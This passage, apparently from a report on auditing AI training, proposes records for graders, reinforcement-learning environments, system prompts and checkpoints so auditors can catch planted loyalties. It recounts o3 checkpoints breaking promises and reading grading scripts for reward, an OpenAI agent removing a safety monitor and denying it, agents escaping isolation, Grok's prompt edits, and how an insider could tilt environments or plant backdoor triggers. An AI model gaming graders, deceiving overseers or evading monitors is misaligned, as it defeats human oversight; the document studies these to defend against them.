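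Storing the scores separately takes little space. At four bytes per score, ten signals for 100 million answers come to 4 gigabytes, far less than the answers themselves or the programs and files behind scores for tasks such as coding. Reviewing the signals takes more effort than storing their scores. OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new signals, and its updates often combine many small adjustments that it has tested separately. An auditor would have to examine the combination as well, because each part of the April update had looked beneficial alone. As with data mixtures, researchers could still experiment freely and declare only the weights used in the final run.

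### What the grader really rewards

A company may describe a grader as rewarding honesty when in practice it gives higher scores to finished tasks. The mismatch matters more if the model learns to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

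The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt might have made the model suspect a test. So they fine-tuned it on invented memos, articles and transcripts that treated the preference as fact. For each comparison they trained two copies. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a coding style, f, while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then calculated

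gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. When the documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9 per cent of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports,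 showed the same pattern.

The evidence for growth over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The team also had to adjust the documents extensively to get reliable results, so a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. But the method did respond to known differences. Redwood Research, a separate group, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and that version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

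A declaration therefore needs more than a summary of the grader's purpose. The auditor should run the grader itself on pairs of answers where the company's stated aims conflict with an easier way to score well. For example, one answer might honestly admit failure while the other completes the task by breaking a rule. The company should declare the results alongside the grader's prompt. If the grader prefers the rule-breaking answer, a model could learn to be honest only when it expects honesty to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, recommends checking for reward-seeking at checkpoints during training.

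The experiment's documents described what graders reward but never showed a model acting on that information. This suggests that an insider could try to instil a loyalty by planting documents claiming that graders reward answers favourable to a chief executive. Højmark and colleagues did not test loyalties, so it is unclear how well this would work. However, an auditor who searched only for examples of loyal behaviour would miss such documents, so the search should also cover claims about graders and rewards.

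### Auditors, the public and the model

Companies can object that disclosing a grader helps models to game it, and the behavior of o3 checkpoints gives them good reason to worry. In one test, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. On some evaluations, intermediate checkpoints searched for grading scripts and read them in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues note that the model in the auditing game by Marks and colleagues had learned from synthetic documents what reward models prefer.

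These reasons justify keeping graders away from the model and from public web pages that its successors may train on, but not from an auditor. The company can publish a hash of the grader's prompt combined with a random secret, and let the auditor read the prompt on the company's own machines. It can keep the prompt out of all training data and off the computers on which the model attempts its tasks. The same arrangement suits preference data, which leading companies treat as a competitive advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

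A constitution is different because its writers want the model to learn its contents, and a document learned in training may not stay secret. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite an earlier version that Anthropic had not yet released. A company should therefore expect the public to see any text it trains into a model. It can keep a grader's prompt private for longer because the model receives only the scores, though over millions of scored answers the model may still learn much about which answers the grader favors.

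## Thousands of reinforcement-learning environments: the DeepSeek-V3.2 training report

To train a model to work as an agent, for example to fix software or plan a trip, a developer uses reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment combines a task, the tools and files the model needs, and a program that scores the result. A rollout is a recorded attempt at a task. The score depends on the tools and files as well as the grader's instructions, so an insider who alters any part of an environment can change which rollouts succeed, and therefore what the model learns.

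Most companies keep their environments private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it made its own in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on the model of the same name. DeepSeek trained the model with an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning for an open model, and its computing budget after pretraining was more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining.

### 85,267 tasks

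DeepSeek lists four groups of agent tasks.

| Group | Tasks | What the model works with | How DeepSeek checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | A live web search service | Comparison with a verified answer, or a reward model that follows a rubric |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real code repositories | The project's own tests |
| Mathematics, logic and data science | 5,908 | A notebook that runs code | Fixed rules applied to the answer |
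| General tasks | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments | A checking program written by a model |

DeepSeek built over 1,800 environments for general tasks and tens of thousands of others for fixing software. The report's introduction mentions "over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 complex prompts", which might suggest that the 1,800 environments supported all the prompts.

DeepSeek built the environments mostly with models. For the general tasks, it gave an AI agent a category, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer. The agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for searching it. It then proposed a simple task and wrote two programs, one to solve the task and one to check solutions. If the solution failed the check, the agent rewrote either program until the solution passed. The agent then made the task harder and updated both programs.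 DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

This procedure shows that a task is solvable and that the two programs agree, but not that the checking program is fair. If the checker accepted only itineraries that used one hotel chain, the agent could rewrite its solution to use that chain, and the task would pass.

DeepSeek checked each software environment against an independent reference, the code change originally meant to fix the problem. It started from millions of GitHub problem reports paired with such changes, and an agent installed the software each project needed. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the original change made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. For search tasks, one agent wrote questions about obscure subjects and several others tried to answer them. Another agent kept a question only if the reference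 answer was correct and all the other answers were wrong.

The trained model's lineage should include the models that write and check its tasks, as well as its teacher models, because a model loyal to a person or group could write tasks that favour them.

Environments can also shape a model indirectly. DeepSeek trained specialist models in six domains and used their output as training data for the final model, which then went through its own reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different last stage, in which the final model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. The quantity that training reduces is the average, over the tokens the model writes, of

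log(model's probability / specialist's probability)

If the model assigns a token ten times the probability that the specialist does, that token contributes about 2.3 to the measure. The measure doesn't use environment scores. An auditor who examined only that stage would miss the environments that shaped the specialists' preferences, so the declaration has to cover those too.

### Inside a trip-planning environment

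DeepSeek prints one of its general tasks in full. A user wants a three-day itinerary starting from Hangzhou, with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions. The price of the second night's hotel determines how strict the other rules are. If it costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0 and must together cost less than 350 yuan. If it costs 200 to 500 yuan, one restaurant with a rating of 3.2 is enough. The model has 15 tools, including functions that list a city's hotels and submit the finished plan.

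Suppose someone wanted this environment to favour an invented hotel chain called Lotus.

| Part | What it contains | Where the preference could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | The user's request | A request for "a well-known chain" in cities where Lotus is the only one |
| Container image | The packaged operating system, programs and files that each attempt starts from | Lotus rooms priced at 490 yuan, which brings them under the loosest rules |
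| Tools | Functions that the model can call | A hotel search that always lists Lotus first |
| Hidden files | Reference answers and test data that the model is not supposed to see | A reference itinerary that treats Lotus as the correct choice |
| Scoring program | The code that checks the plan | A check that forgives misspellings of Lotus but not of its rivals |
| Time limits | The time or number of actions allowed | Slow searches for other hotels, so that plans using them run out of time |
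| Sampling weight | How often training selects the task | More trips to cities where Lotus operates |

The price would be especially hard to notice because the request and the scoring program treat every hotel alike, and 490 yuan is an ordinary price. But a model that chooses Lotus has fewer rules to satisfy, so its plans succeed more often. An auditor who read only the code would find nothing wrong. They would need to notice that Lotus plans scored better, then check the price against an outside source, since Lotus might really charge 490 yuan.

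A declaration should include a hash for each part. For the container image, the company should hash the contents rather than record a version label, because someone can attach the same label to a different image later. If the environment downloads software when it starts, the company also has to record what the environment downloaded.

### Environments from outside suppliers

AI companies buy many environments from outside suppliers, so the person who adds a preference may not work for the AI company. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies. A typical task cost $200 to $2,000, while a convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. They also cite a September 2025 report by *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following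 year.

Even a very small supplier can reach several leading developers. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a company that builds environments for financial work. Four of the top five US labs with closed models are paying customers, according to its chief executive, who also estimates that the environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. At that rate, they would be 8 to 16 times as complex in two years, and an auditor would have more to check in each one. One task in the company's benchmark already includes 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes.

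Individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in Halluminate. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that insiders at the same three companies have also backed another supplier. A declaration should record any such investments held by people who choose or review environments for their employer, although the investments are not evidence of tampering.

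Suppliers often sell the same environment to several customers, since an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much. Auditors can therefore compare the hashes of two customers' copies. Matching hashes show that neither company has altered its copy. If the hashes differ, one company may have repaired a fault, and the auditor can ask to see the change. The comparison can't detect anything the supplier added before the sale, so the company also needs the supplier's records of who wrote each task, which models helped and what instructions they received.

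The supplier's records can't replace the customer's, because Barber and Denain found that suppliers don't always know how customers use their environments. A customer might use an environment for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to generate successful rollouts for a later model to imitate. Those rollouts then become ordinary training documents and belong in the later model's manifest.

### Recording data that does not exist yet

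A company can hash a web page before training because the page already exists. It can't hash reinforcement-learning rollouts in advance, because the model generates this training data during the run. Each batch of rollouts changes the weights, and the updated model then generates the next batch.

The company can still commit to how it will produce the rollouts. Before the run, it should fix the programs, models and prompts that generate environments, the version of every environment it plans to use, and the rule for choosing tasks. The rule should also cover the number of attempts at each task, because DeepSeek's method compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at that task. If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from their scores.

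Researchers therefore need to change the tasks as the model improves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. A company could declare that rule in advance without knowing when each task would reach that rate. If Lotus tasks stayed in training after the model was solving 90 per cent of them, an auditor could see from the log that someone had broken the rule.

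During the run, the training program should record each rollout as it finishes, with:

- the checkpoint that wrote it and the sampling settings
- the hash of the environment and scoring program
- every action, and everything the tools returned
- each score, and whether the rollout counted towards the update

Tool results matter because 59 per cent of DeepSeek's agent tasks used live web search. The same query may return different pages an hour later, so a hash of the environment can't establish which pages the model received. The last item matters because DeepSeek doesn't train on every rollout. It leaves out a rollout with a below-average score if the model's probabilities have changed by more than a set threshold since an earlier version generated it. Someone who altered that threshold could keep the model from learning from certain failures, even if every recorded score was correct.

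*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR, an AI evaluator, and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents had communicated outside their intended isolation. A company therefore also needs to record the state of the environment and scorer during a run.

The company can publish the Merkle root of the new log entries every few minutes, so that an auditor could detect if someone deleted or rewrote a rollout after its root was published. The log wouldn't prove that the training program used the recorded scores. Repeating the run wouldn't settle this either, because small numerical differences soon lead the model to write different rollouts.

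### How much detail to keep

The company could keep this record for each family of environments, each environment, or each rollout. DeepSeek's counts allow a rough estimate of the storage required, although the file sizes below are assumptions.

| Granularity | What it could reveal | Storage | What researchers could still change freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment family | An undeclared generator or supplier, or a family that received more training than planned | 100 megabytes, for 100 families with 1 megabyte of code, prompts and settings each | Any task, file or scoring program within a family |
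| Individual environment | A replaced file, an altered scoring program or a late addition | 5.3 terabytes, for 26,494 environments with 200 megabytes of unique files each | The order and frequency of tasks, within the declared rule |
| Every rollout | The behaviour that earned high scores in practice, and any departure from the sampling rule | A further 2.6 terabytes, for 128 attempts at each of 85,267 tasks | Anything, as long as the log records it |

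The second figure counts DeepSeek's 1,827 general environments plus one for each of its 24,667 software tasks. The third assumes 30,000 tokens per rollout, including tool results, and 8 bytes to store each token together with its probability. That comes to about 31 megabytes per task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that the compute to train on one task costs around $2,400, so storing its rollouts would cost a negligible amount by comparison.

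Saving more of each rollout's state would take much more space. If every rollout changed 10 megabytes of files, keeping those files would add 109 terabytes. Models like DeepSeek's also send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and DeepSeek reuses the selections made when a rollout was generated to train on it. For a model that selects eight sub-networks in each of 58 layers, storing the selections at one byte each would add about 152 terabytes. The company might keep this extra information only for a random sample of rollouts, and keep the text and scores for all of them. Even with a hundred times as many rollouts, the basic log would take 260 terabytes, about a third of the space needed for the weights from 1,000 steps of the largest K2 model.

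Recording only families of environments would give researchers the most freedom before a run, but it would give an insider the same freedom, and anyone could edit the Lotus price without departing from the declaration. Fixing every environment before the run would be too strict, because models often find ways to score highly without doing the task. In software tasks, for example, some have looked up the solution in later versions of the project's files. Barber and Denain's interviewees said it took many rounds of repair to make a scoring program resistant to such tricks.

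A workable compromise would be to declare the environment families and sampling rule before the run, register each environment's hashes automatically before its first use, and log every rollout. A researcher could then repair a scoring program and use the new version within minutes. The auditor would have both versions and could compare the rollouts from before and after the change.

### Why a sample of environments can mislead

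An auditor can't study tens of thousands of environments closely and will want to sample them. If someone altered 10 of DeepSeek's 1,827 general environments, a random sample of 100 would have only a 43 per cent chance of including one. A larger sample would improve the odds, but a more serious weakness is that sampling can miss a preference spread through small effects in many environments, none of which looks suspicious.

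*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a trait can spread even if no scoring program rewards it. In one experiment, a very simple simulated model chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The chance of a reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, but the experimenters made one trait more common among good actions, and that trait spread along with the quality.

The same thing could happen with Lotus. Suppose the model includes a Lotus hotel in 10 per cent of its plans, and those plans succeed 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. If each round of training simply taught the model to copy its successful rollouts, then

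new odds of choosing Lotus = old odds × (0.52 / 0.50)

After 100 rounds, the model would choose Lotus in 85 per cent of its plans. Real training is more complicated, and the advantage might shrink as the model improved, but training would still make the model choose Lotus more often.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, when the amount of computing power is fixed. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion about reward-seeking from a toy model.

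Variety might have this effect because it leaves fewer rollouts for each environment. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100,000 rollouts. If it divides them equally among 10 environments, the model has 10,000 chances to learn a trick that works in only one of them, compared with 100 chances if there are 1,000 environments. In both cases, it has 100,000 chances to learn a strategy that works everywhere. Variety would therefore weaken a preference that helps only in one trip-planning task, but it could strengthen a general habit of favouring whatever the graders seem to favour. This would also benefit an insider who gave many environments the same slight tilt. Van der Weij and colleagues did not study planted loyalties, so it is unknown how well such a tilt would carry over to new situations.

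Auditing a sample can therefore mislead even when the sample is representative. In the Lotus example, an auditor would need about 28,000 rollouts for the 2-point difference in success to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. At 128 attempts per task, the average general environment would produce only about 310 rollouts, so the auditor could examine every environment separately and clear them all. The 4,417 general tasks together would produce about 565,000 rollouts. If Lotus appeared throughout them with the same advantage, the difference would be about nine standard errors and easy to detect.

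This favours logging every rollout and searching the whole log for patterns. The auditor could compare scores for rollouts that help a particular person or company with scores for similar rollouts that don't. If the auditor tested 100 names and flagged every difference larger than two standard errors, about five would be false alarms, but with this much data the auditor could set a much stricter threshold.

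An auditor also can't judge the environments without examining the model being trained in them. Geodesic, a research group, used a toy model to illustrate how the starting checkpoint affects which behaviours reinforcement learning strengthens. In the Lotus calculation, a model that started by choosing the chain in 0.1 per cent of its plans would reach only 5 per cent after the same 100 rounds, instead of 85 per cent. An insider could therefore plant a mild preference during fine-tuning and let environments built in good faith amplify it. To detect this, the auditor needs rollouts from the starting checkpoint.

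Geodesic also points out that a reward doesn't determine the reasoning behind the behaviour it reinforces. One model might choose Lotus for its low price, and another to help Lotus succeed. Both would earn the same scores at 490 yuan a night. The auditor could tell them apart by raising the price in a copy of the environment and rerunning the checkpoints.

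## System prompts and model specifications: the unauthorised changes to Grok in 2025

After training ends, a company can still change a model's behaviour within minutes by editing its system prompt. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain several such edits to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, which people use through an app and through its account on the social network X.

### Four explanations in six months

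In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. Babuschkin described the employee as a former OpenAI worker who hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reverted the change once users pointed it out. Because xAI left its prompts visible, outsiders could confirm the wording, but they had to rely on Babuschkin's account of who wrote it and why.

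In May, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* adds that whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's review process, and that xAI did not identify them. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also planned a team to watch for problem answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Outsiders could see Grok's strange answers but could not check when the prompt was edited or how the edit got past review, and xAI's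 statement described the new instruction without quoting it.

xAI changed the prompt again in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The same week, Grok posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from the prompt on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Models have become better at following instructions since then, but an auditor should still run a model with and without a suspect line, because reading the line may give a poor idea of its effect.

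xAI's later account blamed a system prompt that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this text did not appear anywhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published.

Also in July, users found that Grok 4, then the newest version, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views as a reason to take secret loyalties seriously. If xAI's account is right, nobody inserted this behaviour on purpose, but users would have seen the same searches if someone had deliberately trained it in.

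### What the published prompts left open

Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a text to compare with Grok's behaviour, and made it riskier for an employee to add a crude instruction. Publication didn't show that Grok was running on the published text. Willison attributed the missing July wording to xAI's manual process for updating the repository, and recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Carelessness is a plausible explanation, but the wording would also be missing if a company had deliberately withheld that version.

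Asking the model for its prompt is also an unreliable check. A user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and got a refusal, which looked like a new policy of secrecy. Willison later added that the cause might be a display fault triggered by formatting tags in the prompt. When another user obtained a prompt, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search and repeated it.

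Even an accurate prompt file may not contain the exact words the model receives. xAI lists its prompt repository as mostly Jinja, a language for writing templates. A template has gaps that software fills for each conversation with details such as the date. It can also include conditions that add or remove whole paragraphs. Someone could change the text that goes into a gap without changing the published template. An auditor therefore needs the template, the code that fills it and the finished text.

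If Grok 4 searched for Musk's views because of what it had learned about its maker, reading the system prompt would not have revealed the cause either. To test this, an auditor could run the same weights with the system prompt, without it, and with a version that names a different company and owner. If the searches continued without the prompt, the auditor could test earlier checkpoints to find the stage of training at which they began.

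### Why prompts belong in a training declaration

A training declaration that omits system prompts can miss a goal that an insider moves between the prompt and the weights. A company might reasonably omit them because they aren't training data. For example, an insider could run a model on 50,000 news questions with the February instruction in place, delete the instruction from the records, and fine-tune the model on the answers. The fine-tuned model would probably ignore many of the same sources even without the instruction in its prompt, so anyone who checked only the prompt would conclude that the company had fixed the problem.

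An insider could also train a behaviour into the model and use the prompt to switch it on. The simplest trigger is a password in the prompt, as in Banerjee and Aarne's example, but it could be an ordinary sentence, as in the wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues. The auditor therefore needs the exact prompt that customers get.

Prompts used during reinforcement learning also affect which answers the model tries, and so which habits it learns. Those habits can outlast the prompt, as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models did. The record of each rollout should therefore include the full system prompt. Otherwise, an insider could use a prompt that encouraged loyalty to an executive, let ordinary graders reward the successful attempts, and remove the prompt before release.

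### Deciding what counts as an insertion

xAI called the May edit unauthorised because it had bypassed review and broken company policy. Authorisation is a poor test when the suspect is the chief executive, who may have the power to approve the change. An auditor also needs a written standard for how the model should behave, fixed before the dispute began. A model specification can provide one, as Anthropic's constitution does for Claude.

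OpenAI's specification is useful here because the company dates and publishes each version. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. It also describes OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An auditor who found an instruction like Grok's February one in ChatGPT's system message could call it a breach of this commitment, regardless of who had approved it.

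OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, also restricts the model's goals. Its "No other objectives" rule allows the model to pursue only goals that follow from applicable instructions and from the version of the specification it was trained on. The rule bars the model from seeking revenue for OpenAI or resources for itself, and the list of forbidden goals is explicitly incomplete. A planted loyalty to an executive would clearly break this rule. An insider might defend a milder bias by citing another passage, under which the model should consider the plausible implicit preferences of several parties, including OpenAI.

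The version of a specification matters because the rules change. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. An update on 18 August 2026, recorded in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), changed how models should handle false premises, among other things. The current version, dated 29 October 2026 and introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops most of the rules on style, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

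In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found OpenAI's most basic commitments unchanged. But OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as deleting files or spending money, from "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to "user" level, which users can override. Mowshowitz reports an AI model's opinion that this makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. An auditor judging an agent that ignored side effects at a user's request would still need to know which version applied.

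OpenAI would have to state which version of the specification it used for each training run, because release dates don't show this. It released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, three days before the new specification, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than three weeks after it. OpenAI usually writes the specification to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so it could have trained Terra to follow the new rules before publishing them, and could have begun training Astra under the old ones.

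OpenAI's specification has limits as an audit standard, and the company acknowledges several of them. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the intended behaviour but leaves out most of how training produces it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI warns that the public text may omit some details, and reserves the ability to add instructions through unpublished policies and system messages. Developers who build on OpenAI's models may not know that a system message exists. An auditor would also need the unpublished policies, with dates showing that OpenAI wrote them before the behaviour came to light.

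A departure from the specification is also weak evidence that someone planted it. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its specification, because training can lag behind updates, accidentally teach the wrong lesson, or produce behaviour that generalises poorly to new situations. In October 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This conflicts with the specification's rules on honesty, but it could have happened without any insider's involvement. The auditor has to trace a suspicious departure to a particular prompt, dataset or reward before calling it an insertion.

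OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests designed to cover as many of the specification's statements as possible with a small number of examples. These tests can reveal a broad failure but would probably miss a loyalty with a rare trigger.

OpenAI's process for changing its specification gives some protection. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and people from many departments approve the final text. An executive who wanted to add a line favouring themselves would have to get it past colleagues and then the public. It would be easier to leave the specification alone and change the training. Standards for writing these documents are also new. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that little independent guidance exists and identify eight open problems.

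### Checking what customers receive

The Grok incidents suggest a minimum record for prompts, weights and specifications.

| What to declare | Detail needed | What it could have shown about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text for each product and date, with any template and the code that fills it | Whether the wording xAI blamed in July had been in use, and since when |
| Approval | The author, the approvers, the time and the reason for each change | Who made the May edit, and which reviewers it bypassed |
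| Served version | Hashes of the prompt and weights in use, compared with the declared ones | Whether the text on GitHub was the text Grok received |
| Specification | The version in force for each training run and deployment | Whether xAI intended Grok to consult Musk's views |

GitHub's history isn't enough to establish when a prompt changed, because the person who submits a change can set its date and an administrator can rewrite the history. The company should also give the auditor each prompt's hash before the prompt goes live. Its servers could then refuse any prompt without an approved hash. That would have blocked the May edit unless the person responsible could also change the servers, as an engineer trusted by the chief executive might.

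The check has to cover everything a company serves under a product's name. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for free users and for paying users who had reached their message limit, but left the main paid version unchanged. Companies often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, which gives the file a new hash. The declaration should list the compressed file and the program used to compress it, so an auditor can repeat the compression. It should also list any small add-ons the servers load alongside the main weights.

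A company could show an auditor the right files and serve customers something else. To detect this, the auditor can send questions from ordinary accounts that the company can't link to the audit, then ask for the random seeds behind the answers. The auditor runs the declared weights with the declared prompt and the same seeds, feeds in each answer one token at a time, and counts how often the model would have chosen a different token. Rounding differences between machines will cause a few mismatches even if the company is honest.

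Suppose, for illustration, that those differences affect 0.2 per cent of tokens, and a hidden sentence in the prompt raises the rate to 0.4 per cent. In one 500-token answer, the auditor would expect one mismatch from an unaltered service and two from an altered one, too small a difference to tell them apart. Over 100 answers, the expected counts would be 100 and 200, a gap of about ten standard deviations. A sentence that hardly affected ordinary answers would be harder to detect. If the servers added it to only one conversation in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The auditor should therefore concentrate on subjects where the principal has something to gain.

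Anthropic's prototype for checking that outputs come from a specific set of weights covers part of what auditors must verify. The system prompt needs a separate check, because xAI's February 2025 edit to it changed Grok's behaviour without changing its weights.

Keeping these records would take researchers little effort, since software can save every prompt automatically. Storing 10,000 experimental versions of 50 kilobytes each would take 500 megabytes. Waiting for approval is a bigger burden when a company needs to fix a model's behaviour quickly, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. The company could restore an earlier prompt without delay, because that prompt's hash is already approved. For new wording, two employees could authorise an emergency edit and the auditor could review it the next day.

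## Which runs and checkpoints count: the open training of OLMo 3 and Marin

A company that records every dataset, reward, environment and prompt still has to decide which training runs those records should cover. A released model usually depends on many runs, including some that researchers started for other reasons. Two open projects, OLMo 3 and Marin, publish enough of their work for outsiders to trace which runs a released model depends on.

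### What Ai2 publishes about OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the OLMo 3 language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 20 November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as covering every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency. The table shows how close the release comes to that description for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before answering.

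| Stage | Amount of training data | What is public | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | The data mix, a larger pool of cleaned text, the filtering code, checkpoints | A pool that includes the documents the filters removed |
| Midtraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens | The mix, its source pool, checkpoints from both runs | The weights of OpenAI models that wrote some of the text |
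| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | The mix, its source pool, checkpoints | The same weights, because two-thirds of this mix is midtraining data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | The examples and training code | The weights of the OpenAI model that wrote tests for filtering code answers |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers | The pairs and training code | The training data of the Qwen models that wrote the answers |
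| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | The prompts, the AI grader's instructions, training code | The rollouts, which the release list does not mention |

Ai2 also publishes its training settings and logs, which is far more than most companies disclose, but it published them after training. Ettinger and colleagues call the released mixes reconstructions of the data sampled during the runs. Nobody has reason to doubt them, but a company with something to hide could release a cleaner mix than the one it used, and an auditor couldn't tell without hashes recorded before the run.

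Ai2 planned to train the larger model on 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, leaving about 7 per cent of the planned data unused. An auditor also needs the order of the training data to identify the unused part. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the first OLMo release included tools for this, along with more than 500 checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

The 2.25 million fine-tuning examples include 290 prompts about the model's own identity, which anyone can look up because Ai2 lists them as a separate source. An undeclared set of the same size could teach the model whom to favour while making up only 0.013 per cent of the examples. Ai2 removed about 14,500 examples between training the two model sizes, partly because some contained answers in which the model identified itself as another company's. The two sizes therefore need separate manifests, even though their datasets have almost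 the same name.

Some gaps in the checkpoint record are accidental. Ai2's *olmo 3.1 32b instruct* explains that a checkpointing problem left only the last few reinforcement-learning checkpoints of that model available. In *Steps stage 1 incomplete weights?*, an outside user, KnutJaegersberg, asked why some checkpoints of the earlier OLMo 2 had too few weight files, and the reply confirmed that two were incomplete. An insider who deleted checkpoints to hide something could also blame a technical problem. A company should therefore verify each checkpoint when it saves it and report any failure to the auditor the same day.

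Even a complete checkpoint can change while its name stays the same. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that uses many Ai2 models, records the hash of each downloaded checkpoint as well as its name. It also lists each model's chain of training stages, as an attestation should.

### How Marin announces its experiments

Marin, a project at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, publishes its work while it is in progress. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab". Marin records all its experiments as GitHub issues, which are public discussion threads. Researchers announce a plan there and others can review it before the run starts, so the plan is dated before the result.

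The Marin team sometimes also commits to a forecast. In spring 2026 it started training a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch. The run achieved a lower loss.

A forecast like this would help expose a large undeclared change in data or computing power, but not a small insertion of text. The run's computing budget implies about a trillion training tokens. The 420,000 tokens used to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would be 0.00004 per cent of that. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were 8 points above average, the average over all training text would rise by only about 0.000003.

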